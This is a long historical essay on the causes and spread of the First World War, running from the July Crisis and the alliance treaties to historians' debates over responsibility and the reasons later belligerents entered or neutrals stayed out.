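*The ConflictSpace of Cataclysm* (Vasquez, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) offers a structural explanation. It measures network density, the share of all possible ties in a group that exist, for three kinds of tie between states: alliances, rivalries and territorial disputes. All three densities rose between 1900 and the end of 1913, though by different amounts. The paper concludes that these ties, combined with shared borders, made a war more likely to spread in 1914 than earlier in the century.

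By a rough count, the great powers' own alliances became denser after 1900, which gives this argument its appeal. Its main difficulty is that the increase came before any of the six crises. Six powers make 15 possible pairs. In 1900 four of those pairs were allies (the three within the Triple Alliance, plus France and Russia), a density of 27 percent. Counting Britain's later understandings with France and Russia as ties brings the total to six pairs, or 40 percent. Britain and Russia reached theirs in August 1907, so by this count density was as high when the powers stayed out of the Balkan wars as when they went to war in 1914.

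The ConflictSpace study covers many more states and also counts hostile ties. Some hostile ties were still multiplying, partly because of the crises. Bulgaria, for example, came out of 1913 with new grievances against four neighbours. This could have made a general war somewhat more likely in 1914 than in 1912, but it is hard to believe that it made most of the difference in so short a time. The density of ties can explain why each crisis after 1907 was more dangerous than a similar one in 1900 would have been, but not why the sixth ended peacefully and the seventh did not.

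Density is also the same whether promises are firm or hollow. According to Hall, every pair of states in the Balkan League had an agreement in the autumn of 1912, a density of 100 percent. Nine months later Bulgaria was fighting Serbia and Greece.

The number of crises may matter less than which ties they strain. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) models five of the great powers using data from 1913. Alliances count as positive ties, while rivalries and opposing sides in past disputes count as negative ones. In the model, the crisis most likely to lead to general war is one that raises tensions between the two alliances, between Austria-Hungary and Russia and between Germany and France. The 1912 quarrel over Serbia's port was very nearly this kind of crisis.

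The Balkan crises did not become a general war because Austria-Hungary never attacked. The Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 involved only the Balkan countries and the Ottoman Empire, and did not oblige any great power to fight. *The Spatial Diffusion of War* (Chi, Flint and colleagues, 2014), a later study by members of the ConflictSpace team, found that shared borders mattered most early in the First World War, while alliances and rivalries became more important as it spread. The great powers' alliances could spread a war widely, but only once one of those powers was fighting in it.

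## July 1914: how a Balkan war became a European war in a week

On 28 July 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, a step it had considered and dropped the year before. By midnight on 4 August all six great powers except Italy were at war. In the earlier Balkan crises an important backer had always withheld its support in time to prevent a wider war. In 1914 Germany secretly backed Austria-Hungary at the start and had second thoughts only after the war with Serbia had begun.

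### The secret weeks, 28 June to 23 July

Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Franz Ferdinand and his wife in Sarajevo on 28 June. The conspirators had trained in Belgrade with weapons from a Serbian state arsenal. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, but the Serbian government had not approved it, and officials in Vienna had little evidence either way. On 29 June, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff, demanded mobilization against Serbia. Leopold von Berchtold, the foreign minister, first wanted to know what Germany would do.

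The German ambassador in Vienna at first advised caution. In the margin of the ambassador's report, Wilhelm II called this advice "very stupid" and wrote that the Serbs must be dealt with soon. On 5 July an Austrian envoy, Count Alexander von Hoyos, brought a letter to Berlin. Wilhelm told the Austrian ambassador that Austria-Hungary could rely on Germany's "full support" against Serbia, even if war with Russia followed, and that it should not delay. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque".

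The historian Annika Mombauer explains in *July Crisis 1914* (1914-1918-online) that German leaders welcomed the crisis because they thought they could still beat Russia, but feared they could not in a few years' time. They also saw a chance of winning without a war. If Russia or France backed down, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped to "break the Entente apart", meaning the loose grouping of France, Russia and Britain.

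On 7 July the Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed to provoke a war by sending Serbia demands that it would have to refuse. Only István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, objected. The government then waited more than two weeks to send the demands, partly because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest. Raymond Poincaré, by now the French president, was also due to visit St Petersburg, and Berchtold did not want him and the tsar to receive the news while they could discuss it in person. Leading men in Vienna and Berlin went on holiday to look calm, and they deliberately told their ally Italy nothing.

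Austria-Hungary's ultimatum reached Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July, as Poincaré was leaving Russia by sea, and gave Serbia 48 hours to answer. Serbia accepted almost all the demands but refused to let Austria take part in the murder inquiry, which would have led investigators to Serbia's own intelligence chief. Baron Giesl, the Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade, had orders to break off relations whatever Serbia said, and he did so on 25 July.

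### From the ultimatum to general war

On 24 July Russia's ministers advised Serbia not to resist an invasion, decided to ask Vienna for more time, and sought the tsar's permission to mobilize four military districts if necessary, none of them on the German border. Early on 26 July Russia began its "period preparatory to war", which readied the army without calling up all its reserves. Sir Edward Grey, still Britain's foreign secretary, repeatedly proposed to settle the matter at a conference, as in 1912. Germany gave the idea half-hearted support, and Austria-Hungary did not take it up. When Wilhelm finally read Serbia's reply on 28 July, he thought it removed every reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day and began shelling Belgrade.

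On 29 July Germany warned that it would mobilize if Russia continued its military preparations, and Grey told the German ambassador privately that Britain might not be able to stand aside if France had to fight. The tsar approved general mobilization that evening, but changed his mind after a telegram from Wilhelm and allowed only the partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. During the night Bethmann pressed Vienna to accept mediation. Moltke, the German chief of staff, meanwhile urged Conrad to mobilize against Russia at once. When Berchtold saw both messages, he asked who was in charge in Berlin.

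On the afternoon of 30 July the tsar gave way to his generals and ordered general mobilization to begin the next day. On 31 July Austria-Hungary also ordered general mobilization. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilizing and gave France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral. Russia did not stop, and France replied that it would act in its own interests. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August and Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany that night.

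| Date | Declaration of war | Did a treaty require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary on Serbia | No |
| 1 August | Germany on Russia | No, since Russia had not attacked Austria-Hungary |
| 3 August | Germany on France | No, though France now owed Russia its help |
| 4 August | Germany on Belgium | No, and the treaty of 1839 forbade the invasion |
| 4 August | Britain on Germany | Arguably, under the treaty of 1839 |
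| 5 August | Montenegro on Austria-Hungary | Not under any great-power alliance |
| 6 August | Austria-Hungary on Russia; Serbia on Germany | No |
| 8 August | Montenegro on Germany | Not under any great-power alliance |
| 11–12 August | France, then Britain, on Austria-Hungary | No |

### What the treaties required

People often describe 1914 as a chain of treaties going off one after another. The texts give this picture very little support.

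Germany and Austria-Hungary promised in 1879 never to let their "purely defensive agreement" become aggressive, according to the preamble in German History in Documents and Images' *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)*. The articles, which the online collection *Primary Documents* gives in full, covered an attack by Russia or by another power with Russian support, even if that support went no further than threatening "military measures". Russia's mobilization was such a measure, but Serbia had not attacked Austria-Hungary, so the treaty did not oblige Germany to fight in 1914. Germany nevertheless declared war on Russia, five days before its ally Austria-Hungary did.

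Russia had no treaty that obliged it to defend Serbia, but it was unwilling to back down again and risk losing its last ally in the region.

France had the clearest obligation. The convention of 1892, printed in Jilin University's *The Franco-Russian Alliance Military Convention*, required France to attack Germany with all its available forces if Germany attacked Russia. Germany met that condition by declaring war on Russia on 1 August. France mobilized but kept its troops ten kilometres behind the frontier, partly to show Britain that it was not the aggressor, and Germany declared war on France before France had attacked anyone. France and Russia again did not follow the convention's clause on automatic mobilization. Read literally, it obliged them to mobilize all their forces at once when Austria-Hungary began to mobilize against Serbia on 25 July, but neither did so for days. According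 to a history by the French Ministry of Defence, two of the Frenchmen who prepared the convention, General Miribel and the war minister, Freycinet, had feared from the beginning that it would drag France into a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia.

Britain had no alliance with France or Russia, but within a few years its informal tie to France had produced a limited commitment. On 3 August Grey read the House of Commons a letter of November 1912, in which he had told the French ambassador that talks between their military staffs bound neither government. If either expected an unprovoked attack, the two would only discuss what to do. Grey said that Britain did not even know the terms of the alliance between France and Russia. But his speech in Hansard also shows that France had come to rely on the staff talks and the friendship behind them. Trusting Britain, it had moved its fleet to the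 Mediterranean and left its northern and western coasts undefended. Grey felt that Britain could not stand by while a German fleet bombarded those coasts, and on 2 August he had promised to protect them, subject to Parliament's approval.

Britain went to war on the legal ground of its guarantee of Belgian neutrality. Even so, Grey quoted Gladstone's looser 1870 reading of that guarantee, and argued that the considerations of honour and interest were at least as strong in 1914 as they had been in 1870. Luxembourg shows how much the wording of a guarantee could matter. Its neutrality rested on a collective guarantee from 1867. *A Popular History of The Great War* quotes Grey's conclusion that no signatory had to defend Luxembourg unless all of them did. The German invasion of 2 August therefore placed no obligation on Britain.

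### The allies that stayed out

Italy and Romania both had treaties with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but neither fought in August. The treaty texts in Pribram's *The Secret Treaties of Austria-Hungary* (1920) show how easily they could refuse. Italy had to help an ally that two or more great powers attacked "without direct provocation". If an ally felt so threatened by one great power that it started the war itself, Italy owed it only friendly neutrality. Austria-Hungary had also promised to reach agreement with Italy, and to compensate it, before occupying any territory in the Balkans, but it sent the ultimatum without consulting Italy. Grey understood that Italy regarded the war as aggressive and so outside a defensive alliance. *Primary Documents* also records a 1902 understanding between Italy and France that each would stay neutral if the other was attacked.

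Romania's treaty with Austria-Hungary, renewed in February 1913, applied only to an unprovoked attack on a part of Austria-Hungary bordering Romania. King Carol wanted to join his allies anyway, but his ministers and party leaders overruled him on 3 August.

The wording of their alliance promises gave Italy and Romania an excuse to stay out, since each could truthfully say that its promise did not apply. Both also claimed Austro-Hungarian territory where many Italians and Romanians lived, so they had little wish to see Austria-Hungary win. Germany had the same excuse, because its promise did not apply either, but it chose to fight.

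### How a war in the east began with an attack in the west

Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August but sent most of its army west because of the plans the general staffs had made for a war against two enemies.

France and Russia intended to make Germany divide its army. Their convention of 1892 committed 1,300,000 French and 700,000 to 800,000 Russian soldiers to act so quickly that Germany would have to fight "simultaneously on the East and on the West". In 1912 the French and Russian chiefs of staff, Joffre and Zhilinsky, planned a rapid Russian attack on East Prussia, which Mental Floss describes as a way to draw German troops away from France.

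Germany planned to fight one enemy at a time, a strategy usually called the Schlieffen Plan after an earlier chief of staff. Russia was large and had fewer railways, so its army would take weeks to assemble. Germany would use those weeks to defeat France, then move its troops east. France had strong fortresses along its border with Germany, so the main German force would go through Belgium. It needed the railways around the Belgian fortress city of Liège, so it had to capture the city within days, before the Belgians could reinforce it. Seven of Germany's eight field armies assembled in the west.

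Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. If Russia mobilized, the German generals had to attack France, whatever France was doing, because each day of delay left them less time before the Russian army was ready. German mobilization also led directly to an invasion, while Russia, France and Austria-Hungary could all have mobilized and waited. Russian leaders insisted in July that their mobilization did not make war unavoidable. That was true of their army, but it did not take the German plan into account.

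Russia's planning was also rigid. The staff had no proper plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. The generals' best argument to the tsar on 30 July was that a partial mobilization would disrupt the railways if he later needed a general one.

On 1 August Wilhelm's ambassador in London reported that Britain might stay neutral, and perhaps keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that it was impossible to improvise the deployment of a million men. The staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern campaign in 1913. The ambassador had misunderstood Grey and there was no offer, so nobody found out whether Moltke was right. But even if the offer had been real, Germany could not easily have accepted it, because it had prepared only one way to go to war.

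The plan even limited what German diplomats could say. When Grey asked France and Germany to promise to respect Belgian neutrality, France agreed at once. The German foreign minister doubted whether he could answer at all, because any reply might reveal part of the campaign plan.

### Belgium's refusal

At seven in the evening on 2 August, Germany offered Belgium what it called friendly neutrality. Belgium would keep its independence and possessions after the war if it let the German army through, but Germany would treat it as an enemy if it refused. Hansard records that Grey read these terms to the Commons the next day, along with the twelve-hour limit for a reply. Belgium refused, though its army was much smaller than Germany's.

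Germany's offer would have spared Belgium a fight it could expect to lose, but Wolford points out that Belgium could not trust the promise behind it. Under the treaty of 1839, letting the German army through would also have given France a reason to treat Belgium as an enemy and weakened Belgium's claim on the powers that guaranteed its neutrality. Refusing at least gave it a chance of powerful allies. King Albert appealed to George V for diplomatic help. On 4 August the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the Commons that Britain had to protest and ask Germany to respect Belgium's neutrality, according to the press report *Mr. Asquith Makes a Statement* (Papers Past). Britain's ultimatum to Germany expired that night.

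### Alliances, railways and miscalculation

The alliances helped spread the war even though the treaties did not require most of the declarations of war. Germany's blank cheque to Austria-Hungary went well beyond its treaty commitment, and the political scientist Jack Levy argues that such alliance commitments played a large part in the war's spread. Austria-Hungary would not risk fighting Russia without German help. Russia found it easier to stand firm because Poincaré had just assured it of French support. By one account, Serbia rejected part of the ultimatum because it expected Russian support. France then had to choose between fighting beside Russia and facing Germany alone later.

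After 1918 many Germans told a cruder version of this story, in which "blind loyalty" to Austria-Hungary had dragged their country into the war. *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy* finds that unpersuasive, and the events of early July support this judgement, since Berlin was urging Vienna to hurry. Otte (2014), in *July Crisis*, denies that the alliance system played a decisive role for much of the crisis and blames the failings and miscalculations of the men in charge. This explanation fits Italy and Romania well but Germany less well, because Berlin's miscalculation on 5 July was about how far an alliance promise would frighten Russia.

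In *War by Time-Table* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the war on mobilization by railway. He argued that statesmen who meant only to threaten found that their mobilization plans left them no way to stop. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), Jack Snyder asked why the French, German and Russian staffs all planned to attack when modern rifles and artillery favoured the defender. He traced this largely to the staffs' own interests and habits. An offensive plan gave an army more independence from politicians and more reason to demand men and money, and it let generals believe that they would control events.

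Railway timetables explain well why Germany attacked France and Belgium over a dispute in the Balkans, and why it did so within three days of declaring war on Russia. They cannot explain why Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, because it took a month to act after Franz Ferdinand's assassination and no country's railway plans hurried it. Timetables did not make Russia mobilize either. The tsar cancelled a general mobilization on 29 July, and nothing about the railways prevented him from doing so again.

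A third account treats the crisis as a contest of threats. Vasquez argues in *1914*, a chapter of *Contagion and War* (2018), that the major states entered the war "because they were allies playing a coercive game that failed". Germany backed Austria-Hungary firmly so that Russia would stay out, as it had in 1909. Russia prepared its army to make Austria-Hungary stop, and Germany then threatened to mobilize unless Russia stopped. Each expected the other to give way, but the steps each took to make its threat convincing also made its army readier to attack. By 31 July the generals on both sides feared that the enemy would strike first, which gave them a reason to start the war that the threats had been meant to prevent. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) is similar in spirit and spreads responsibility among all the governments.

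Uncertainty about Britain made the contest more dangerous. German leaders thought that Britain would probably stay neutral, while Russia and France hoped that it would not. Critics have since said that Grey could have prevented the war by promising early to support France. They are probably right about the effect on Germany, given how Bethmann behaved after the warning of 29 July. But Grey feared that a firm promise would make France and Russia readier to fight, and he was in no position to make one because most of the cabinet would not have agreed to it before Germany threatened Belgium.

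### Did Germany choose the war?

In 1919 the victors made Germany and its allies formally accept responsibility for the war. Between the world wars many historians came to think that Europe had slid into it. The German historian Fritz Fischer overturned that view in 1961 with *Griff nach der Weltmacht*, translated as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. He argued that German leaders wanted Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and knowingly accepted the risk of war with Russia and France. He later argued that they had been preparing for such a war since December 1912.

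The evidence for the first claim is strong. Wilhelm's promise explicitly covered a war with Russia. German generals had told the politicians for years that war should come "the sooner the better". In the last days of July, Bethmann took care to let Russia mobilize first, so that Germany would appear to be defending itself. The second claim is weaker, because Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in the summer of 1913, when there was a good opportunity for war.

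A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later, whereas a pre-emptive attack forestalls an enemy that seems about to strike. In *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990), Levy argued that German leaders most wanted a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Their second choice was a continental war against Russia and France, their third was a negotiated peace, and their last was a war in which Britain joined their enemies. This ranking explains why they were willing to fight Russia and France for most of July, and why Bethmann tried to restrain Vienna only when it became clear that Britain might fight too, which had puzzled earlier writers.

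A preventive motive depends on how likely a later war seems. In an invented example, Germany values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and continued peace at 50, and subtracts 20 for fighting any war. If its chance of winning is 0.6 in 1914, fighting then is worth 40. If the chance falls to 0.4 by 1917, a war then is worth only 20. If p is the probability that war will come later anyway, waiting is worth 20p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 30p. Fighting now looks better once p is above one in three. Mombauer finds that all the great-power governments believed that a major war was coming sooner or later, which in this example makes p close to one. Such fatalism could lead a government that expected its chances to worsen to choose war now, even if it was not eager to fight.

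Austria-Hungary had a similar motive on a smaller scale. Wolford complains that Vasquez pays too little attention to Serbia's growing power. The Balkan wars had raised Serbia's population from about 3 million to 4.5 million and made its appeal to the Serbs inside Austria-Hungary more dangerous. Serbia could not convincingly promise never to use that strength.

Historians still disagree about how to divide the responsibility. In 1914-1918-online, Mombauer concludes that every government bears some, but not equally, because Austria-Hungary and Germany created the crisis and the others reacted to it. That seems the better reading of the evidence, since Austria-Hungary ruled out a diplomatic success in advance and no other government did anything comparable. The main evidence against it is Russia's general mobilization. The tsar ordered it while Germany was still asking Austria-Hungary, however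 feebly, to negotiate, and it ended whatever chance that effort had.

### Levy against Vasquez

Levy and Vasquez argued over these explanations in a 2020 exchange about *Contagion and War*. Levy made two objections. The first was that if a contest of threats had spread the war, there should have been serious threats throughout the crisis, but they came only on 29 and 30 July, after Austria-Hungary had already gone to war.

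The dates mostly support Levy. From 5 to 23 July Germany and Austria-Hungary were hiding their intentions, so the other powers had no threat to answer. The ultimatum of 23 July looked like a threat but was not meant to coerce Serbia, because coercion needs a demand that the other side can satisfy and Vienna had already decided to reject the reply. There was some coercion before 29 July, however. Russia's preparations of 26 July were partly meant to make Austria-Hungary hesitate, and on the same day Bethmann told the German ambassador in St Petersburg to warn Russia that preparations aimed at Germany would make Germany mobilize.

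Vasquez's account can survive this objection if it covers only the spread of the war. The book explains the local war and its expansion separately, and a five-day contest is enough to explain an expansion that took a week. Having only two days, 29 and 30 July, may even have made the crisis worse, because threats crossed with offers of mediation and governments acted on telegrams that were already out of date. The standoff that began in the winter of 1912 lasted for months, which gave each side time to find out what the other would accept.

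Levy's second, deeper objection is that the outbreak and the spread had the same causes, because Vienna would not have moved without Berlin. If so, there was never a separate local war that later spread. Germany's promise of support started the war with Serbia and also committed Germany to fight if Russia intervened. Vienna and Berlin both discussed that possibility before Vienna sent the ultimatum. Wolford reached a similar conclusion from the evidence in Vasquez's own book.

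Vasquez's argument is more convincing for the states further from the original dispute. Belgium fought because the German army wanted to cross its territory, and Britain fought because of Belgium and because it feared a German victory in France. Neither had a stake in Serbia. Japan and the Ottoman Empire entered later in the year because, according to Vasquez, they saw a chance to gain territory. None of these states would have entered without the first war, but their motives were new.

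The evidence on Germany, Russia and France supports Levy's argument. The summer of 1913 is close to a test of it, because Austria-Hungary had the same quarrel with Serbia then but lacked Germany's backing, and it did not attack.

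## Who entered the First World War later, and why, 1914 to 1917

After the first week of August 1914, states that had no part in the quarrel over Serbia also joined the war. In *Contagion and War*, Vasquez groups the entries into three waves (1914, 1915–16 and 1917) and explains them by six processes of contagion. The table matches each process with one state that fits it well, though most states entered through more than one process.

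| Process | How it brings a state in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | A tie to a belligerent draws the state in | Portugal, 1916: it seized German ships at the request of Britain, its old ally, and Germany declared war |
| Contiguity | The state lies next to the fighting | Belgium, 1914: it lay between the German army and Paris |
| Territorial rivalry | The state claims land that a belligerent holds | Italy, 1915 |
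| Opportunity | The war makes some gain cheap | Japan, 1914 |
| Economic dependence | Trade or loans tie the state to one side | United States, 1917 |
| Brute force | A belligerent leaves the state no real choice | Greece, 1917 |

### Japan and the Ottoman Empire

Japan had been Britain's ally since 1902. On 7 August 1914 Britain asked Japan for limited naval help against German armed merchant ships. Japan's foreign minister, Katō Takaaki, wanted a full declaration of war, because Germany held a naval base at Tsingtao, on the Chinese coast, and several groups of Pacific islands. This alarmed Britain, which tried to narrow its request. Japan declared war anyway on 23 August, and by early November it had captured the base and the German islands north of the equator.

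Nobody had offered Japan these gains. Britain's entry into the war mattered most, because the British navy could stop Germany from reinforcing its colonies. Japan's alliance with Britain also favoured joining the war, but it covered only attacks in eastern Asia and India, so it was more a pretext than an obligation.

The Ottoman Empire signed a secret alliance with Germany on 2 August 1914. Germany was already at war with Russia, so the treaty required the Ottomans to fight too, but they stayed out for nearly three months. Britain, France and Russia offered to guarantee the empire's territory if it remained neutral, but the Ottomans had little reason to believe such a promise from Russia. Germany offered ships and money. Two German cruisers joined the Ottoman fleet in August with their crews still aboard. The German retreat from the Marne in September gave cautious Ottoman ministers a reason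 to keep waiting. Germany sent gold in October, and on 29 October the fleet, under a German admiral and with the war minister's approval, attacked Russian ports. Russia declared war within days.

Vasquez treats the Ottoman entry as another case of opportunism, though it is a weaker example than Japan's. The Ottomans hoped to recover lost land, but they also wanted a great power to protect them from Russia, and they had looked for one before the war. Their treaty with Germany eventually brought them into the war, but it did not set a date for their entry.

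### The auction for Italy

Italy's allies had started a war without consulting it, which gave it a good excuse for neutrality. According to 1914-1918-Online, France, Russia and Britain all approached Italy in the first eight days of August to win its support. Their offers included the Austrian cities of Trento and Trieste, and Valona, a port in Albania. Britain also made neutrality expensive, because Italy depended on British raw materials and the British blockade intercepted cargoes that might go on to Germany. Italy's ambassador in London thought Italy should not jeopardise its good relations with Britain, which left joining the war as the only way to get the blockade relaxed.

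Germany urged Austria-Hungary to make Italy a better offer. Austria-Hungary refused until late March 1915, when it offered the Trentino, the district around Trento, but nothing around Trieste. By then Italy's foreign minister, Sidney Sonnino, had sent the British government a much longer list of demands.

How much each power would concede to Italy depended on how its own war was going. Britain and France had failed to break through on the western front and were doing badly against the Ottomans at the Dardanelles. Rauchensteiner (2014) writes in *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy* that they were ready to meet almost any Italian demand. Russia was winning in the Carpathians and expected Austria-Hungary to collapse, so it saw less need for Italian help. It also objected to Sonnino's claim to Dalmatia, a coast that Serbia wanted.

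Italy signed the secret Treaty of London on 26 April 1915 and promised to enter the war within a month. According to the extracts in *Primary Documents*, Italy would receive the Trentino and the land up to the Brenner Pass, Trieste, Istria, Dalmatia, Valona and the Dodecanese islands, as well as a loan of at least £50 million. The official text, published by His Majesty's Stationery Office as *Agreement between France, Russia, Great Britain and Italy* (1920), limits the Dalmatian promise to the northern part of the coast and many of the islands. Its first article required Russia to keep a minimum force facing Austria-Hungary, because Italy's main military worry was having to fight the whole Austro-Hungarian army.

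Austria-Hungary might have failed to keep Italy neutral even with a more generous offer. Its chief of staff, Conrad, hoped to take back any land it gave up at the first chance. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, made a similar argument in a telegram on 29 April, urging Vienna to give way because the victor could make good any sacrifice. As Rauchensteiner points out, the prospect of retaking the land made a concession bearable to Austria-Hungary but worthless to Italy. Belgium had faced the same commitment problem in August 1914.

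Britain and France were offering Italy enemy land that they did not want for themselves, so Italy had less reason to fear that they would take it back. Even so, after the war Italy got Trieste, Istria and the land up to the Brenner but not Dalmatia, which they had also promised. Woodrow Wilson, the American president, had not signed the treaty and rejected its terms, and Britain and France were content to give Italy less.

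Soon after Italy signed, in early May, German and Austro-Hungarian forces broke through the Russian lines at Gorlice–Tarnów in Galicia. Italy might have waited if it had not already committed itself. It declared war on Austria-Hungary on 23 May, although most Italians opposed the war and did not know what their government had signed. The expectation that Italy would enter also helped to prolong the fighting in the east. Rauchensteiner writes that Russia, now facing defeat, made no move towards peace because it knew that Italy was about to join.

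### Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria had no binding alliance with either side, though Russia had been its traditional patron until 1913. It wanted Macedonia, which Serbia had held since the Balkan wars. Hall (2016), in *Bulgaria*, judges that the Bulgarian government would have fought for whichever side guaranteed its national aims. The Entente wanted Bulgaria to advance on Constantinople to rescue the landing at Gallipoli. But Serbia, an Entente ally, would not give up Macedonia, so the Entente could offer only part of it, and only after the war, when Serbia would presumably have gained land from Austria-Hungary. The Entente also offered some Ottoman territory in Thrace.

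Germany and Austria-Hungary could promise Bulgaria all of Macedonia at once, because they were planning to conquer Serbia anyway. The Ottomans added a strip of their own land with a railway to the Aegean. According to *Bulgarian-Turkish relations in the summer of 1915*, they gave it up because they could not keep fighting that year without reopening the land route to Germany. That summer the Entente was failing at Gallipoli and Russia was retreating. Bulgaria signed an alliance with Germany on 6 September 1915 but attacked Serbia only in mid-October. Makarov (2025), in *Reasons for Bulgaria's entry into World War I*, stresses that by then Belgrade had already fallen and most Serbian troops were facing the Germans and Austrians.

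Bulgaria's entry had consequences that the bargain had not covered. British and French troops landed at Salonika, in neutral Greece, to help the Serbs. The Bulgarians pushed them back to the Greek frontier and wanted to drive them into the sea, but Germany forbade it because its commanders preferred to keep those troops tied down there. According to Hall, the commanders may also have doubted that Bulgaria would go on fighting once it was safe, since it already had what it wanted. An immediate reward can easily bring an opportunistic state into a war, but it is hard to keep that state fighting afterwards.

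The front at Salonika then drew in Greece. Greece had a treaty with Serbia but had not honoured it in 1915, and its king, Constantine, wanted to stay neutral. In 1917 the Entente forced him to abdicate, and the Greek army joined the Entente side. Shirkey expects belligerents with very large aims to be the most likely to override another state's neutrality like this. If so, brute force would be linked to the commitment problems that produce such aims.

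Romania had been allied to Austria-Hungary and Germany since 1883, but the land it most wanted, Transylvania, was in Hungary. The pro-German King Carol died in October 1914, and his successor, Ferdinand, leaned towards France. The prime minister, Ion Brătianu, negotiated with the Entente for two years.

The National Archives' *Overview* reports that Russia at first rejected Romania's terms, and that the Entente powers gradually dropped their objections as the war went badly in the east and at Gallipoli in 1915. The same defeats, however, persuaded Brătianu that it was too dangerous to join. General Brusilov's successful Russian offensive in the summer of 1916 broke the deadlock, because it made the Entente look like the winning side while it still badly wanted help. In a treaty of 17 August the Entente promised Romania Transylvania, the Banat, part of Bukovina and more Hungarian land as far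 as the Tisza river. It also promised supporting offensives in Galicia and from Salonika, according to *Romania's Attempted Occupation of Transylvania*.

Romania badly misjudged the risk when it invaded Transylvania on 27 August 1916. Bulgaria's entry into the war in 1915 had left Romania with hostile borders to both the north and the south. German, Austro-Hungarian, Bulgarian and Ottoman troops attacked from both directions and had occupied the south of the country, including Bucharest, by early December.

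### Territory against alliances

Vasquez suggests that when a state's territorial aims conflict with its alliances, it usually pursues the territory. Italy and Romania are the clearest cases, since both attacked an ally that held land they claimed. Japan and the Ottoman Empire don't test the idea, because their alliances didn't conflict with their ambitions. Bulgaria is only a weak test, because its old tie to Russia no longer committed it to fight.

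Two cases are not many, and they are likely to overstate the pull of territory relative to loyalty. Allies that took their promises seriously had mostly entered in the first week, and those still neutral in 1915 had already found a way out of their treaties. Austria-Hungary had also made these alliances partly to keep two neighbours with claims on its territory quiet, so their failure during a long war is weaker evidence about alliances between states without such claims.

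### Why join late?

Something must have made joining worthwhile for the states that stayed out in August 1914 and entered later. For Italy, the blockade made staying out more damaging while the offers for joining improved. Shirkey argues more generally that late joiners respond to unexpected events and to new commitment problems that the war creates. If one side looks likely to win far more than anyone expected, a neighbour may fear that the victor will be too strong to be held to any promise. Italy feared this of a victorious Austria-Hungary, though it also wanted land that it could hardly have got by staying out.

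An opportunist may plan from the start to wait, so late entry does not require a surprise. E, the weak state in the earlier example, would gain spoils worth 40 on the winning side and lose 20 by fighting. At even odds, its expected gain from joining either side is zero. If E waits for a battle that raises one side's chance of winning the war to 0.8, its expected gain from joining that side is 0.8 × 40 − 20 = 12. E gains by waiting even though it cannot know in advance who will win the battle.

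Waiting is also risky, because a side that is winning needs less help and may offer less for it. If the leading side cuts its offer to 24, joining is worth 19.2 − 20 = −0.8, and the state stays out. The best moment to join is therefore when a side has begun to look like the winner but still thinks it needs help. Brătianu seems to have thought that moment had come in August 1916, when he asked whether the centuries would bring "another moment as propitious". Italy tried to time its entry the same way in June 1940.

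Liebel tested the idea that states outside a war learn from its battles, using a new record of battles in the wars between states from 1823 to 1988. Liebel used Cox models to estimate how each factor changes the chance that a state still at peace will join at a given point in the war. An outsider's power, distance and alliances determine how strongly it responds to news from the front. A battle can change its decision, for example by bringing the fighting closer or knocking an ally out of combat.

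Liebel ran the models on all the wars and again without the two world wars, and concluded that pre-war conditions and wartime events together explain late joining better than pre-war conditions alone. Four case studies are consistent with this. Piedmont-Sardinia in the Crimean War, Brazil in the Second World War, China in the Korean War and France in the Gulf War each cared about the war from the start, but first chose to stay out and joined after conditions had changed.

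The First World War supports Liebel's main point but also shows why battles are hard to use as a measure. The Entente's defeats in 1915 led it to offer Romania more, but they also made Romania less willing to join. A model that includes battles but not the offers that followed them can measure only the combined effect.

### The states that stayed out

The neutral states, which Vasquez considers after those that fought, are the natural comparison group for these explanations. If the same pressures acted on them, those pressures alone cannot explain why other states joined.

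Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Denmark, Norway and Sweden stayed neutral throughout the war. All of them had a land border with a belligerent, and Switzerland bordered four once Italy had joined. A shared border alone therefore explains little about which countries entered the war. Location mattered greatly when an army wanted to cross a country, as the German army did in Belgium. The Netherlands lay almost as close to the German line of march, but Moltke had dropped an earlier plan to cross Dutch territory, partly because he wanted Germany to keep trading through a neutral neighbour. The Dutch and the Swiss also kept large armies mobilized, which made an invasion less attractive.

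Denmark had a territorial claim as good as Italy's or Romania's, but it stayed neutral. Prussia and Austria had taken Schleswig from it in 1864, and many Danes still lived there under German rule. Germany, however, had the strongest army in Europe, and no friendly force could reach Denmark in time to help. Italy and Romania had claims against Austria-Hungary, which by 1915 looked weak. Territorial rivalry seems to have led to war only when the state also had a fair chance of taking the land. Denmark got northern Schleswig back in 1920 through a vote.

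Trade also drew some neutrals into the war but not others. American exports to the Entente roughly quadrupled between 1914 and 1916. When Germany began to sink neutral ships without warning in February 1917, it attacked that trade directly, and the United States declared war in April. Norway depended on Britain far more than the United States did and lost about half of its merchant shipping, mostly to German submarines, yet it never declared war. Unlike the United States, which could decide the war and was almost out of Germany's reach, Norway could do little to affect the result and was exposed to German attack.

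Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States, offering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona as the reward. Mexico had a grievance over losing that land in the 1840s, but it had no hope of retaking it and declined. The proposal became public in March 1917 and helped bring the United States into the war.

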